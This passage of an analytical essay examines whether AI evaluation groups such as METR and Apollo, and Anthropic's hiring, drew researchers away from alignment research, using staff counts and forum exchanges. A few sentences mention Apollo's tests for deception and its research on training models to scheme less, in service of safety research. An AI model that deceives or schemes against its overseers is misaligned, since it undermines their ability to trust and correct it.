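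The early record partly supports them. In September 2022, ARC was already telling applicants that it wanted measurements companies could base commitments on. In 2024, Barnes told Filan that METR also worked on responsible scaling policies, recommending what safeguards companies should adopt given a test result. In the 2026 exchange, Barnes said that METR's aims had been fairly constant, but that she wouldn't be surprised if she had once put more emphasis on conditional commitments. She now described METR's purpose as keeping the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe. She said METR would keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future systems were, and would try to explain instead of persuade.

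One defender of the scaling policies replied that interest in evaluations came before if-then commitments and had attracted more resources at almost every stage. Tests can also be useful without any such commitment, for example by informing the public or showing a company that one of its safeguards doesn't work. Habryka accepted that METR's interest in evaluations was older, but thought evaluations became the popular thing to work on at about the same time as the policies did.

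The dates suggest that both were partly right. According to Anthropic's changelog and METR's site, the first version of Anthropic's policy dates from 19 September 2023, and Barnes's team published its explanation of such policies a week later. Apollo had about seven people by then, and METR had perhaps 20 by the end of the year. The two groups together had about 50 staff in September 2025, so nearly half of their growth came after the policies became prominent. The people who had already joined can't have been responding to a published policy, though some may have been attracted by the idea.

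Apollo's founders gave another reason, that tests for deception would give developers more than one attempt at alignment. A researcher could find this convincing even if they expected every company to abandon its commitments.

It is less clear whether people made career choices because of Anthropic's promise in particular. One commenter wrote that many had. Karnofsky answered that there was probably some truth in such claims. But he said he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what and who had relied on it, and couldn't remember coming across a case himself. Few people would say publicly that they had chosen a job because of a promise that later failed, so the shortage of examples isn't strong evidence either way.

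Habryka's figure of 60% looks too high if it refers to people. He first thought that almost half of all safety talent worked at Anthropic and that most of the company's safety work revolved around its scaling policy. After the defender of the policies disputed this, he agreed that he had overstated the ratios and guessed that the policy was responsible for 15% to 20% of Anthropic's work. Even if half the field worked there, this would be only 8% to 10% of the field. By McAleese's count, METR, Apollo and the UK institute had about a sixth of technical safety staff, which brings the total to about a quarter.

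This sum mixes two different estimates of the field's size, and it leaves out the people who worked on similar policies at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, think tanks and government departments. The total would reach 60% only if those people outnumbered everyone already counted. The share of money that moved could differ from the share of people, but Habryka didn't give separate figures.

### Anthropic and the UK institute hired more

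Barnes thought that Anthropic had affected the supply of experienced researchers far more than METR had. From memory, she named 21 people at Anthropic who had spent several years on safety teams at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and nine others who had worked full-time on safety at universities or nonprofits. She expected to be wrong about two or so of the 30, and thought there were probably about 30 more who were atypical cases or whom she was unsure of. By the same standard, METR had two to four.

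Another commenter agreed, writing that METR hadn't significantly reduced the supply of technical safety researchers, while Anthropic had reduced it massively. They thought Google DeepMind had done moderate harm, partly offset because many people prefer to live in London and might otherwise have had no suitable job.

McAleese counted 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic in 2025 and 31 people at METR, so if those figures are right, size doesn't explain the gap. However, the count may well have missed people at Anthropic. Some of the 30 were also among the company's founders in 2021, before METR existed, so Anthropic's staff list reflects earlier moves as well as hiring while METR was growing.

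Barnes's comparison shows which employer competed harder for experienced people, but it doesn't directly show which one reduced alignment research. A researcher who moves from OpenAI's alignment team to Anthropic's may continue much the same project, in which case the field hasn't lost a researcher. When METR hires an alignment researcher to build tests, the person's work changes. METR could therefore reduce alignment research more per hire than Anthropic while reducing it much less in total.

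Anthropic's hires could also move to other work. Habryka thought that tuning AI models after their main training had drawn away many people who used to contribute to AI safety. He thought most of this work had little to do with the risks he worried about, although companies sometimes call it safety. If many of Anthropic's hires moved into it, the loss to alignment research would be much greater. Barnes's list doesn't show what the 30 people were working on in 2026.

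Habryka accepted that METR had taken less talent than Anthropic or OpenAI, but thought that METR and Apollo together ranked next after the AI companies. A reply pointed out that the UK AI Security Institute was much larger than either. It had about as many technical staff as the two combined, so Habryka's ranking holds only if he was comparing private organisations or treating the pair as one employer. The reply also suggested that Coefficient Giving, the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, had more people with the general and communication skills that Habryka valued.

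### Apollo hired alignment researchers but gave some of them alignment work

Apollo has published nothing as detailed as Barnes's list, but its early technical staff fairly clearly came from within the alignment community. The six it had in mid-2023 had all done alignment research before.

Fewer of the six would meet Barnes's stricter standard, which requires having had a full-time job, not just having done research. Hobbhahn, for example, was a student in 2022. But even if only half of them met it, that would still be a higher proportion than the quarter of METR's technical staff who did.

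If none of the six had left by 2025, they made up about a third of the 19 people McAleese counted at Apollo that year. At least two early members later moved to Goodfire, so the real share was probably lower unless later recruits also came from alignment research. By the end of 2025 Apollo was advertising for software engineers and a lawyer as well as researchers, which suggests that some later recruits did not.

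Apollo is harder to classify because it hired for interpretability, which accounted for between a fifth and three-fifths of the jobs it planned to fill in its first open hiring round. Interpretability is a separate branch of technical safety from alignment research in the narrow sense, but researchers who left interpretability jobs elsewhere for similar ones at Apollo could keep working on the same questions, as Sharkey did after leaving Conjecture.

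Apollo gave these researchers colleagues and a budget, which may have helped interpretability research. The group's work on parameter decomposition continued after Sharkey moved to Goodfire. Some of that work might have happened anyway at Conjecture or another employer, but it would still be wrong to count everyone on Apollo's interpretability team as lost to alignment research just because Apollo was mainly known for testing models.

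The evaluation staff also did some alignment research, first helping OpenAI train its models to scheme less and later studying why models might learn to scheme.

One commenter in the 2026 exchange thought that METR and Apollo had both moved substantially away from the if-then strategy at least a year earlier. Habryka replied that he was confused about what METR's strategy was now, though he thought it was good to help people understand what AI could do. By 2026, therefore, a researcher choosing between an alignment job and Apollo faced a smaller difference than the phrase "evaluation group" suggests. During Apollo's first two years, the difference depended on which team the researcher joined.

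### Whether jobs or people were scarce

When an alignment researcher leaves, their employer usually tries to hire a replacement, and the loss to alignment research depends on whether it can find one. Suppose a field has ten alignment jobs and 15 people able to do them, and METR opens and hires one of the ten who have those jobs. The old employer hires one of the five without alignment jobs, so the field still has ten alignment researchers and gains an evaluator. It loses a few months of work and the difference in ability between the old researcher and the new one.

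Now suppose only eight people can do the ten jobs. Two jobs are already empty, and a third becomes empty when METR hires one of the eight. The field then has one more evaluator and one fewer alignment researcher.

The experience of Apollo and MATS in 2023 and 2024 suggested that the field had more capable beginners than places, and competition remained intense as training expanded. By 2026, many research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 people were due to complete a fellowship that year, more than three times McAleese's estimate of the number of people doing technical safety work in 2025. There were clearly far more beginners than openings, even though some people complete more than one fellowship and many graduates never look for a job in the field.

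When METR hired a recent graduate as a research assistant, this was unlikely to leave an alignment team short of staff, because a team that would have hired the graduate could have chosen someone else from a long list of applicants. The obvious examples are the four people in the table who had only studied or held short-term posts.

Employers wanted experienced researchers who could work independently because they had too few senior staff to supervise beginners, and adding more beginners didn't help with that. When METR hired an experienced researcher away from another group, that group could therefore lose both the person's own research and the juniors they would have trained.

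By mid-2026 METR had the same shortage. According to 金融界, government bodies, companies and religious groups had asked it for help understanding or testing AI, and Barnes said there was far more work than her team could cover.

A few months earlier, she had claimed on LessWrong that METR had done little harm to the supply of technical safety researchers. That may be true so far, but her difficulty in finding people suggests it may not stay true. If experienced evaluators are that scarce and METR succeeds in hiring many more of them, it will take some from groups that can't easily replace them.

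METR can avoid taking people away from alignment research in two ways. It can hire experienced people from outside AI safety, as it did with several of its engineers and more recently with people from Google and OpenAI. It can also train beginners, as it did with the research assistants it promoted in 2023. Training takes longer and uses senior staff's time, but only training relieves the shortage of people who know the field.

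If alignment jobs are scarce because donors have limited money, paying for an evaluator may prevent another group from hiring an unemployed researcher. This didn't obviously happen to ARC's theorists, who had money left over after the evaluators separated. It is more plausible for independent researchers, since one commenter urged donors to be wary of funding them until groups like Apollo had all the money they needed.
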